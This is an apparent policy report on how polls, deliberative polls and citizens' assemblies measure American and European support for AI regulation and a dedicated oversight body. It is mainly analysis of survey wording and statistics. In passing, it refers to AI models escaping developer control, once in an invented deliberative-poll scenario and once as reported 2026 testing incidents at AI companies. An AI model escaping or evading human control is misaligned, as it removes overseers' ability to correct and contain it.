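| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies or the government lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
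| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21%, none 17% |

Fox presented its December result as evidence that voters don't know who should steer AI. The tech industry was the most common answer, but the answers for Congress, the president and the states add up to 61%. The industry led partly because Fox listed it as a single option and split the government into three.

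In Verasight's survey, however, companies came out well ahead even though government was one of the options. The most likely explanation is the word "responsible". A driver may hold the carmaker responsible for safe brakes and still want the government to inspect them. If voters think of AI in the same way, Verasight measured whom they would blame for an accident, which is a poor guide to whether they want companies to oversee themselves.

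Fox's May question suggests that much of the disagreement in December came from making respondents choose only one answer. When respondents could rate each option separately, the shares who wanted each to have a great deal of responsibility added up to 144%, which means many people wanted this for more than one. A September CBS/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults found the same preference for sharing the work between companies and government (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

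The standard polls therefore show that most people want the government involved, and that many also expect companies to do much of the work. People have no settled view on which part of the government should act, and when Navigator offered respondents experts from outside both government and industry, they liked those experts best. These findings don't go as far as showing that the public is divided.

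### Support for a particular body or test

Navigator described a new agency as similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and a third of respondents put it among their three choices. But in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The University of Maryland, which briefs people before asking their views, found 80% support for a new federal agency in July (Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

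These results are compatible. A person can favour a new agency and still trust three other candidates more, and Navigator would not have counted her among the 33%. Some people in the Harris poll may also have been drawn to the word "bipartisan". The 33% figure still shows that a new agency is less attractive when independent experts are also an option. In practice, someone would have to appoint those experts, pay them and give their findings legal force. A dedicated oversight body run by experts at arm's length from ministers might satisfy both people who favour an agency and people who prefer independent experts, but none of these questions described one.

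Large majorities support specific oversight powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed in July wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards.

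The clearest poll question about an actual institution was about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI exists only by executive action, so a future president could abolish it. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of its June survey, 64% supported putting CAISI into law, 17% opposed it and 20% were not sure. The question included a long paragraph explaining what CAISI is, and most respondents may have been hearing of it for the first time. Those in favor were supporting a testing office that already exists, with no new power to stop a model.

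### Distrust of government and companies

Many of the people who want the government to act also expect it to do badly. In a May 2026 CBS/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, two-thirds said US government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways (CBS News, 2026). Annenberg found a month or two later that 68% thought the government had regulated too little. If both figures describe the same public, at least a third of Americans must hold both views, because the two percentages add up to about 135%.

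Their doubts could have two explanations. Someone who wants strict rules but expects Congress to do nothing would tell CBS that policy will fail, and so would someone who thinks officials are too slow or too partisan to regulate AI well. CBS didn't ask people for their reasons. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll offers some support for the first explanation, since 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough and 54% said the same of Congress. But about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, which suggests that a change of president wouldn't reassure everyone. A legislator who believes the first explanation should simply pass a law, while one who believes the second should also worry about who can appoint and dismiss the new body's head.

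Trust in companies is no higher. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, between 8% and 18% of voters, depending on party, trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The group published the poll in December 2025, the same month that 28% of Fox's respondents chose the tech industry to oversee AI. The sponsor wanted a result that looked bad for the companies, which may explain some of the gap between the two polls. But someone could also think that only engineers understand AI and still doubt that their employers will let them be careful.

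### One survey, eight questions

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research and polling organisation. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight differently worded questions, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| What the question offered | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
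|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill in Congress that would require safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| More focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process that White House officials were considering | 65% | 19% |
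| Safety standards led by the government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Testing by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

At the low end, the question began with a statement that the federal government "has been working with major AI companies" to let its experts test the most advanced models before release. It mentioned cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons as risks. It then gave supporters' argument that testing would catch serious risks early, and critics' argument that it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. Finally, respondents had to support or oppose "government safety testing on AI models".

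In the poll at the high end of the range, people read descriptions of two approaches and chose one. Under "No regulation", AI systems would face no requirements and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "Regulatory guardrails", developers of advanced AI would have to adopt safety and security measures, including ones to prevent AI from "being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". The question included no argument against guardrails.

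AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. This means that if it repeated the same question with many samples of this kind, about 95% of the results should fall within 4.2 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of 1,007 people the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007) ≈ 3.1 points.

AIPI's figure is larger, presumably because it weighted some respondents more heavily than others to match the electorate. Even 4.2 understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats respondents as a random sample of voters, but AIPI recruited them from online panels they had signed up for.

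The margin of error for the difference between two results is larger than the 4.2 points for a single result. It would be about 4.2 × √2 = 5.9 points if different people had answered each question, and it is usually smaller if the same people answered both. Chance therefore can't explain the 19-point gap between 59% and 78%. It can easily explain the gap between 65% and 69%, so the order of the questions in the middle of the table means very little.

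A margin of error also doesn't measure whether a question was fair. AIPI could have surveyed 100,000 people and cut the margin to less than half a point, and the two questions would still have produced different answers. Repeating a question tends to produce a similar result. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in competitive Senate states chose guardrails over no regulation in April, close to the 78% the institute found nationally in June. A legislator who saw only those two polls could take their agreement as confirmation, although both used the framing that produces the highest number.

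### Why the answers differ

The eight questions describe different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the whole range. A voter could sensibly support guardrails against bioweapons and oppose government testing. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a question, but its published questionnaire doesn't mark which questions it split. If everyone answered every question in order, they had already read about bioweapons and loss of control many times before they reached the guardrails question.

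A better test keeps one option the same and changes the alternative. AIPI did this with a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Support for almost exactly the same ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was guardrails. That 42-point drop is more than twice the range that the institute reports for oversight. Support for a ban on new local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to regulated ones.

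Questions of this type are called forced choices. Their advantage is that a government also has to choose between options and can't approve of them all. But they measure which of two options people prefer, and a person may prefer one without liking it. As a group, the respondents ranked the options consistently, since they preferred guardrails to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and guardrails to no regulation. A campaigner could still report, with an accurate number, that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI.

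"No regulation" was also a weak alternative to offer respondents. The companies that signed the White House accord propose to check their own models and hire auditors, not to leave the models unchecked. The question comparing government-led with company-led standards is closer to that proposal, and 62% supported government-led standards. None of the eight questions offered the remaining alternative, giving the work to existing regulators.

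Support may also depend on who would be in charge. The question at the low end described testing that the current administration had already arranged, and 56% of Democrats supported it, against 65% of Republicans. When the institute asked about a bill in Congress to require safety tests, 72% of each party were in favour. Compulsory testing thus had more support than voluntary testing, mainly because more Democrats backed it. The two questions also differ in other ways, but some Democrats may well have read "the federal government" as President Trump, whom 94% of Democrats in this sample disapproved of.

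By contrast, the comparison with medicines made little visible difference. When a question mentioned that some officials want AI models to go through a review like the one for new drugs, 68% chose formal review. When another question described a formal review without mentioning drugs, but referred to other products that could affect public safety, 65% supported it. The gap is within the margin of error. A proper test would show half the sample the drug comparison and the other half Narayan's comparison with the internet.

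### Easy agreement and missing costs

The institute's largest majorities came from three statements that people could agree or disagree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI that is smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

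Survey researchers distrust this format because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or to finish sooner. This tendency is called agreement bias, or acquiescence. A pollster can estimate it by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build such systems without first proving control, and checking whether the two results match. AIPI's published questions include no reversed versions, so nobody can say how much of the 86% is due to agreement bias. The bias probably doesn't account for most of that figure, since only 6% disagreed.

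The statement about Congress also combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should address it. A person who doubts the risk but thinks Congress should look into it has no good answer.

None of the three statements mentions a drawback either. Few people would object to an off switch that has no drawbacks and always works. The institute acknowledges that its question did not specify a mechanism, and that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem. People might feel differently about a switch that let officials cut off a system that hospitals depended on.

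When a poll doesn't make people choose between goals, they can support ones that conflict. Most respondents in the September CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down as well. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% preferred to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

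People still tend to support rules when poll questions mention drawbacks. Quinnipiac's 86% supported independent standards even if these slowed development, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Five of AIPI's eight questions mentioned red tape, slower innovation or government influence over companies, or set AI opportunity against safety review. More respondents favored oversight on all five. But the questions described these drawbacks vaguely, and didn't ask whether people would accept a delay of two weeks but not a year, or how much public money an oversight body should get.

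### Opinions that people hold loosely

People answering a poll sometimes give opinions they already held, but they also form some during the interview because it feels rude or foolish to have no view. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many answers are of the second kind. They can't tell from a single percentage, but they can look for a few signs.

The share of people who say they don't know depends on the question. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, but 33% of the same people were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In Fox's December poll, the published answers on who should oversee AI account for nearly everyone. Fox's voters may have been much surer than Annenberg's respondents were a few months later, but more probably many of them picked an answer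 without having a real preference. That would also help explain why the four main answers divided as they did.

Repeat interviews also help show how stable people's opinions are. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and calculated the correlation between their answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. These figures are moderate, so many individuals could have changed their answers even where national percentages look steady. Opposition to data centres also rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, so opinion on AI can shift quickly when an issue affects people locally. The centre published no correlation for the question on regulation.

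A third sign is how much the subject matters to people. In October 2026, 21% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues on which they most wanted the president and Congress to focus. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living. People can sincerely want more regulation of AI and still rarely think about which agency should do it.

### What a legislator can learn from a poll

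Polls give legislators good evidence of whether the public wants more or less AI regulation. In all eight AIPI questions, respondents preferred oversight to the alternative by at least five to two, and no major poll found a majority for less regulation. Views also differ unusually little by party. Someone who opposes any federal role can't dismiss this support as an effect of wording, because no reasonable change of wording has reversed it.

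Polls can also track change if the pollster keeps the question the same. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polling rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, which is more informative than any comparison between Navigator's and Annenberg's results. Legislators can also use polls to find weaknesses in a plan. If people trust independent experts more than a new federal agency, a bill that lets the president dismiss the agency's head at will may lose some of its supporters.

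The polls are much weaker evidence for creating a particular institution. The 71% who supported mandatory safety tests could favour either the FRONTIER Act, which needs no new agency, or the bill from Sanders and Casar, which needs one. AIPI told respondents that companies would conduct the tests, but not which public body, if any, would supervise them. The polls also don't show how large an agency should be, when it could halt a model, or what should happen if it and a company disagree.

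A better poll would tell every respondent that Congress has decided to require tests of advanced AI before release, so that nobody could use their answer to support or oppose regulation in general. It would then ask who should run the tests: a new agency, the Commerce Department, or private auditors licensed by the government. Randomly chosen groups would see the options in different orders, and one group would also see an estimated annual cost. If the new agency was the most popular choice in every version, its supporters would have a much stronger case than they have now.

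Even then, people would be answering based on a few sentences. The one-third of Annenberg's respondents who couldn't choose between the federal government and the states might reasonably want to know what each has done so far, and who would pay, before answering.

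## What people conclude after hearing both sides

In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 3,610 registered voters a briefing on AI and arguments for and against a new federal agency to regulate it, then asked whether they wanted one, and 74% said yes. The survey is one of the few direct tests of whether Americans still want a dedicated oversight body after reading the case against it. Deliberative polls, in which people also talk to each other and question experts, are a stronger method, but those on AI have mostly dealt with other questions.

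### How the Maryland survey worked

Respondents took the survey online and alone. They first read a general briefing on what AI can do and its possible benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours. The briefing also described concerns, from stolen data to systems that humans can no longer control, and noted that some experts thought such fears exaggerated. For most proposals, respondents then read arguments for and against and rated how convincing each one was before giving their own recommendation. They rated the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), then chose whether to favour or oppose it.

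Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the entire text beforehand to make sure that the briefings were accurate and balanced, and that the arguments were the strongest each side was making. The Program for Public Consultation revised the text in response to their comments. It also ran a readability test to check that someone with a high school education could follow the material.

The agency in the survey came from a Senate bill, the Digital Platforms Commission Act. It would have four functions:

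- monitor AI programs and their uses, and try to anticipate problems
- define best practices, with input from AI experts, industry leaders and other professionals
- recommend AI regulations to Congress and the executive branch
- enforce whatever AI regulations the government has adopted

The body respondents considered is weaker than the one the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed. It would recommend rules rather than write them, and it could license a model or stop a release only if Congress passed a law for it to enforce. Respondents saw no budget or staff numbers, though one of the objections they read was about a "massive bureaucracy".

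Respondents reached the question about an agency late in the survey, after sections on deepfakes and on AI that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They had already read that software for detecting unemployment fraud had wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. They had also read as many arguments against testing such software as for it. But someone who has just read about people losing their homes may be more likely to support an agency than someone who is asked the question on its own.

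### Support despite convincing objections

Respondents read four arguments about the agency, starting with one in favour and then alternating. The table gives the results from the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains the full questionnaire with its answers.

| Argument | Found it convincing | Found it very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: AI affects many areas at once, so problems fall through the cracks between agencies | 84.5% | 41.5% |
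| For: a single agency would help the US lead in setting global standards | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Against: existing agencies already cover AI, and a new one would duplicate their work and over-regulate | 51.0% | 19.6% |
| Against: a single agency would be easier for companies to lobby and shape | 61.2% | 22.4% |

In the end, 73.8% favoured the agency and 25.7% opposed it. Support was 68% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. It varied less by place, from 71% in the most Republican congressional districts to 75% in the most Democratic ones.

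The stronger of the two objections, about regulatory capture, convinced 62% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. Since 73.8% of respondents favoured the agency and 61.2% found the capture argument convincing, at least 35% must have done both. Someone can consistently believe that a single agency would be easier to lobby and still prefer it to the present arrangement. But anyone drafting a bill should take the objection seriously, because it worries many of the agency's supporters. Rules on when staff may leave to work for AI companies might matter more to those supporters than promises to keep the agency small.

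The ratings from 0 to 10 show how firm the support was. Two-thirds of respondents (66.6%) rated the agency 6 or higher, 14.7% gave it a 5, which the survey labelled "just tolerable", and 18.5% rated it lower. At least 7 of the 74 percentage points of support therefore came from people who found the agency no better than tolerable, and at least 7 of the 26 points of opposition came from people who could tolerate it. Fewer than one in five respondents found the agency unacceptable, which may be more useful than the 74% figure to a legislator seeking a durable compromise.

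The researchers also asked two-thirds of the sample about an international treaty on "large-scale" AI, the survey's term for something close to advanced AI. Member countries would agree on rules to ensure, for example, that human operators could always shut the systems down, and an international agency would inspect projects for compliance. Again, more people found the argument in favour convincing (85%) than the argument against (58%), which was that such an agency would violate national sovereignty and surely abuse its power. Seventy-seven percent wanted the United States to work towards the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

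In its press release, the Program for Public Consultation described the 77% as support for the international agency. That is a fair reading, since respondents had just read about the agency, but the final question mentioned only a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. Some people may like a treaty and be much less keen on foreign inspectors.

### What the later surveys repeated

The University of Maryland team has asked about several of the same proposals since 2024. The table shows the share in favour each time.

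| Proposal | February 2024 (registered voters) | July–August 2025 (adults) | February 2026 (adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% | Not reported | 80% |
| A treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | Not reported | 77% |
| Tests before use for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI once it is in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
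| A treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% | 79% |

The 2025 survey of 1,202 adults used the full method, with a briefing, expert review and arguments. National support for testing barely changed from 2024, when 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans favored it. But Republicans were now slightly more supportive than Democrats, by 84% to 81%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump had returned to office between the two surveys, so the shift may be the same partisan effect that appeared in the AI Policy Institute's question on government testing.

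The arguments against testing also became more persuasive. In 2024, the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation convinced 51%. In 2025, every argument against testing that the team reported convinced at least 59%. People still reached the same conclusion, which suggests that their support for testing doesn't depend on finding the opposing arguments weak.

In July, the team published a national survey of 2,509 adults, conducted in February 2026, that repeated the agency question. Support had risen by six points overall. Among Republicans it had risen by 11 points, to 79%, while 85% of Democrats were in favour. The margin of error for the overall change is about three points, so the overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance if the samples are comparable.

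The Program for Public Consultation picked its 2026 questions because they had drawn bipartisan support before, according to its report *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). It then announced that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally. That total can't show how often Democrats and Republicans agree in general, because the researchers had left out the questions on which the parties were likely to disagree. The selection matters less for the agency, since the team couldn't have chosen questions on which support was about to rise.

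The other reason is that the 2026 respondents probably didn't get the full briefing. The team mentions briefings and opposing arguments when describing the earlier surveys that the questions came from, but not when describing this one. The 2026 results describe the agency in a single sentence listing the same four functions. If that was all people read, the 80% should be grouped with the opinion polls, and only the 74% from 2024 is an informed answer.

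Comparing the two figures can't show how the briefing affected support. Support may have grown over two years in which AI became much more powerful. It may also be higher when people don't see any objections. In 2024 respondents were asked for their decision on the agency only once, at the end, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. Researchers could measure the briefing's effect by giving the full briefing to a random half of the sample and only the description to the other half.

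### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The method is a response to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. Learning about AI regulation takes hours, and one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so most people sensibly spend the time on something else. A deliberative poll gives a small sample of them the time and a reason to learn.

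*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a large 2021 poll on climate and energy that illustrates the procedure. NORC selected a nationally representative sample of 962 Americans and a separate control group of 661. Both groups answered a questionnaire in early August. The 962 then received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, and discussed them by video in 104 small groups.

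Software moderated the discussions. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. Each group chose its two most important questions to put to panels of experts in sessions for all participants. In late September, the participants and the control group, which had not deliberated, answered the questionnaire again.

Participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions. At the usual statistical threshold, chance alone would produce about four such changes. Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change, and majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. Participants didn't agree with every proposal, however, and most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural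 gas.

### What the control group is for

Suppose researchers run a deliberative poll on whether to create a dedicated oversight body for advanced AI. Between the two questionnaires, a company announces that one of its models escaped during a test, and news outlets cover the story widely.

| Share supporting the body | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
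| Control group | 58% | 63% | +5 points |

The members of the control group saw the news but took no part in the discussions. If the news changed both groups' opinions equally, the effect of deliberation is the change among the people who deliberated minus the change in the control group:

(70 − 60) − (63 − 58) = 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Without a control group, the organisers would have credited the deliberation with twice as large an effect. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change is called "difference in differences". *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) used this method to analyse a deliberation that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta.

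The calculation depends on the assumption that the two groups would have reacted similarly to events. That is reasonable if both are random samples and most of the people invited take part. It is less reasonable if the people who agree to spend hours discussing AI also follow AI news most closely, because news of the escaped model might have changed their minds more than the control group's even without any discussion.

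### Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado control group had 67. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, including the legal responsibilities of companies that develop AI and of those that use it. They also discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing.

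Colorado's law covered predictive algorithms, which help employers choose whom to hire or landlords choose tenants. It didn't cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and software, so the participants were not judging frontier models. A tenant may want a right to know why an algorithm rejected her without having an opinion on who should test a model that can break into computer systems. The participants' conclusions about the law are therefore at best indirect evidence on whether advanced AI needs a dedicated oversight body.

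Colorado had already postponed the law from February to June 2026 when the participants met, and by July 2026 the state had replaced it with a narrower one. In between, Governor Jared Polis convened people from industry, consumer groups, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new framework (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Organisers of a deliberative poll on AI have to write detailed briefings about proposals that may have changed by the time they publish the results.

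The numbers of participants also limit what such a poll can show. For a simple random sample, the margins of error on a single percentage near 50% would be:

202 people: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 202) ≈ 7 points

52 people: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 52) ≈ 14 points.

If half of the Colorado participants supported a proposal, statewide support could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. A state legislator would learn little from that about whether the proposal had a majority.

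The margin for a difference in differences depends on how many people changed their minds in each direction. In the invented example, suppose that 18% of the people who deliberated switched to supporting the body and 8% switched to opposing it, which gives the net change of 10 points. In the control group, 12% switched to support and 7% to opposition. If each switch to support counts as +1, each switch to opposition as −1 and no change as 0, the variance of the change is 0.18 + 0.08 − 0.10² = 0.25 for the people who deliberated. For the control group it is 0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05² ≈ 0.19. With as many people as in Stanford's national groups, the margin of error would be

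1.96 × √(0.25 / 202 + 0.19 / 273) ≈ 8.6 points.

The hypothetical 5-point effect is smaller than this margin, so it could easily be due to chance. With groups as small as the ones from Colorado, the margin would be about 17 points, and only a large change of opinion could be detected. With as many participants as the climate poll had, the margin would be 4.6 points, just small enough to detect the effect. A government that wanted to know whether deliberation changes minds about an oversight body would therefore need about a thousand participants, unless it expected a large effect.

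Stanford held another deliberation in November 2025 on a subject closer to advanced AI. The Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the lab, describes it as an industry-wide forum of 503 people from the United States and India. The topic was how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, rather than who should oversee the companies.

### More knowledge and more support for AI in Norway

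In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) report on a Norwegian deliberative poll about three possible uses of AI by public authorities: choosing where refugees should settle, running a welfare-to-work programme and making parole decisions. After learning about these uses, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions. The poll had a control group, so there are good grounds for attributing the change to the event rather than to the news.

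The average may hide differences between groups. People also expressed significant concerns, which varied by party and social background, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* ("Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), an overview of the wider project by NORCE, the research centre that hosted it.

The Norwegian result is compatible with the American surveys. A person can come to accept AI in parole decisions and also want a strong body to check it, and may accept it because she expects that oversight. Norwegians also tend to trust their public authorities more than Americans do, and the uses they considered were specific and limited. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that deliberation on AI is just a way of producing support for regulation. Participants' views seem to depend on what they learn about, and a briefing on a parole system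 is very different from one on a model that might escape its developer's control.

### Who writes the briefing

The people who write the briefing have more influence over the result than any single participant. A control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but it doesn't protect against a slanted briefing, because a one-sided event would change minds too, perhaps by more.

The Maryland team's expert review is a useful but imperfect safeguard. Before answering the treaty question, respondents read that more than half of AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction. They also read that other experts considered such fears unrealistic and without evidence. Only the first statement included a figure, which may have made it more memorable. Both statements may be accurate, in which case a reviewer who checked only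 for accuracy would have had no reason to object.

One argument against the agency included the false claim that "we've never had an agency for one type of technology before". The United States has had a Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975. The reviewers were supposed to confirm that the arguments were the strongest in circulation, and such arguments can include false claims. If this claim had any effect, it probably lowered support for the agency, so it isn't a reason to distrust the 74%.

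In a paper on the University of Bergen's website, Sveinung Arnesen, who led the Norwegian project, advises organisers to use balanced material and a diverse set of experts. But someone still has to decide what counts as balanced. Organisers could test a briefing by having supporters and opponents of a new agency each write a version, then giving each version to a random half of the sample. The choice of author would matter little if both halves reached similar conclusions. A gap between them would be a better measure of uncertainty than the margin of error.

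Briefings also go out of date. In 2024 the Maryland team introduced loss of control as a "long term or hypothetical" concern, a common view at the time. After the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a fair briefing would have to describe what those companies' models did during testing. Updating the text would make it more accurate, but it would also make the new results harder to compare with the old ones.

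### Who takes part

The Maryland respondents had all signed up for online survey panels. The sample provider invited panel members at random and used quotas to get the right mix of people, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, education, party and other traits. Weighting corrects for problems such as a shortage of older people, but not for differences that nobody measured. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. In the 2024 survey, three-quarters of respondents said they had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI.

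As in the AI Policy Institute's polls, the margin of error does not account for this. In 2024 it was between 1.3 and 1.8 points, about what the formula for a simple random sample gives, so it apparently did not account for the weighting either. The team seems to have been more cautious in 2026, when it gave a margin of 2.9 points for 2,509 people, compared with 2.0 from the formula. Even if support among panel members were 20 points higher than in the population, the 74% would still mean that most of the population was in favor.

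A deliberative poll can lose the advantage of a better sample when people decide whether to attend. Someone with two jobs or a sick parent is less likely to give up a weekend than someone who is retired and interested in technology. Organisers can pay participants, and they can look for differences in opinion by comparing the first questionnaires of people who came and people who declined. But they can't know how the people who declined would have reacted to the discussion.

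Many of these studies also share researchers. Fishkin and Alice Siu of Stanford worked on the Norwegian poll and contributed to the report on the Meta forum. Their experience is valuable, but a replication by a team with no stake in the method would be more convincing than another success by Fishkin, who invented it.

### How 77% can become 51%

The Maryland surveys found 77% support for an international treaty on AI in both 2024 and 2026, but voters in a Fox News poll were split 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries. Respondents to Maryland's 2024 survey had read a briefing, which probably explains the difference. They knew that other countries would also have to accept inspections, whereas someone who hears only about coordination may imagine the United States holding back while China goes ahead.

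However, the briefing is probably not the main reason, because support was also 77% among the 2026 respondents, who seem to have seen only a short description. In both Maryland surveys, people could favour or oppose the treaty without giving anything up for it. The AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban on more powerful AI showed that support can fall sharply when people have to weigh a proposal against an attractive alternative.

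The 2024 ratings support this explanation in part. Only 67% rated the treaty 6 or higher, so at least 10 of the 77 percentage points of support came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. They would be the first to switch if another option appealed to them. But even without them, support would have been well above 51%, so some people who liked the treaty would also have had to prefer the alternative. A negotiator can reasonably conclude from the two results that most Americans would accept a treaty, and that many would drop it if they thought it would make the United States lose its lead.

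### Whether changed opinions last

Some of what people learn in a deliberation will fade after they return to their usual news and friends. Researchers can measure this only by questioning participants again much later, as the organisers of the climate poll did after a year. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites earlier research by Fishkin and colleagues, which found that taking part in a face-to-face deliberation indirectly affected how people intended to vote a year later. That suggests a lasting effect on civic engagement, but people can stay engaged and still forget why they favoured a particular agency.

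How much fading matters depends on what a government wants to know. People's answers at the end of the event are the relevant ones if it wants to learn what they would choose when well informed, just as a jury's verdict stands after the jurors forget the evidence. To judge whether a new oversight body would keep public support for years, the government needs to know what people think later, including those who never took part.

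The political theorist Cristina Lafont has made the related objection that the more participants in a small deliberating group change their minds, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to represent. If 60% of the public opposed a licensing regulator and a sample came to support it after a weekend of discussion, most citizens would still disagree with the result. The government would have to make the case to them, and the reasons participants gave for changing their minds would probably help it more than the percentage who did.

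## What citizens' assemblies on AI have done and recommended

Citizens' assemblies produce written recommendations, usually with reasons that a government can answer, whereas deliberative polls produce percentages. Of four European panels whose members had several days to think about AI, only one, on facial recognition and similar technologies in the UK, called for a new independent regulator. A Belgian panel wanted stronger EU powers. British participants who discussed healthcare described good regulation, but the published summary includes no request for a new body. An EU-wide panel treated AI as one subject among many. The organisers did not ask any of the four panels what should happen if advanced AI escapes human control.

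### From the question to the vote

Whoever commissions an assembly chooses its question, which limits what members are likely to recommend. Members can reject an AI regulator if a ministry asks whether the country needs one, but they may never discuss regulators if it asks how AI should develop.

Organisers then recruit members in two steps. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Organisers send out thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool. They draw the panel at random from this pool, within quotas that keep it close to the population on several traits at once. For example, a panel of 100 in Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 of the 100 might need to have a college degree.

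Belgium used this method in January 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the foreign ministry sent 16,200 letters to addresses from a commercial database. Half went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, because they are less likely to volunteer. Of the 1,170 people who accepted, the organisers drew 60. The group matched the organisers' targets well, but only 17% of members had no more than a lower secondary education, against a target of 22%. The organisers gave people aged 16 to 24 about a third of the seats, far more than their share of the population, because the youngest would be voting in European elections for the first time.

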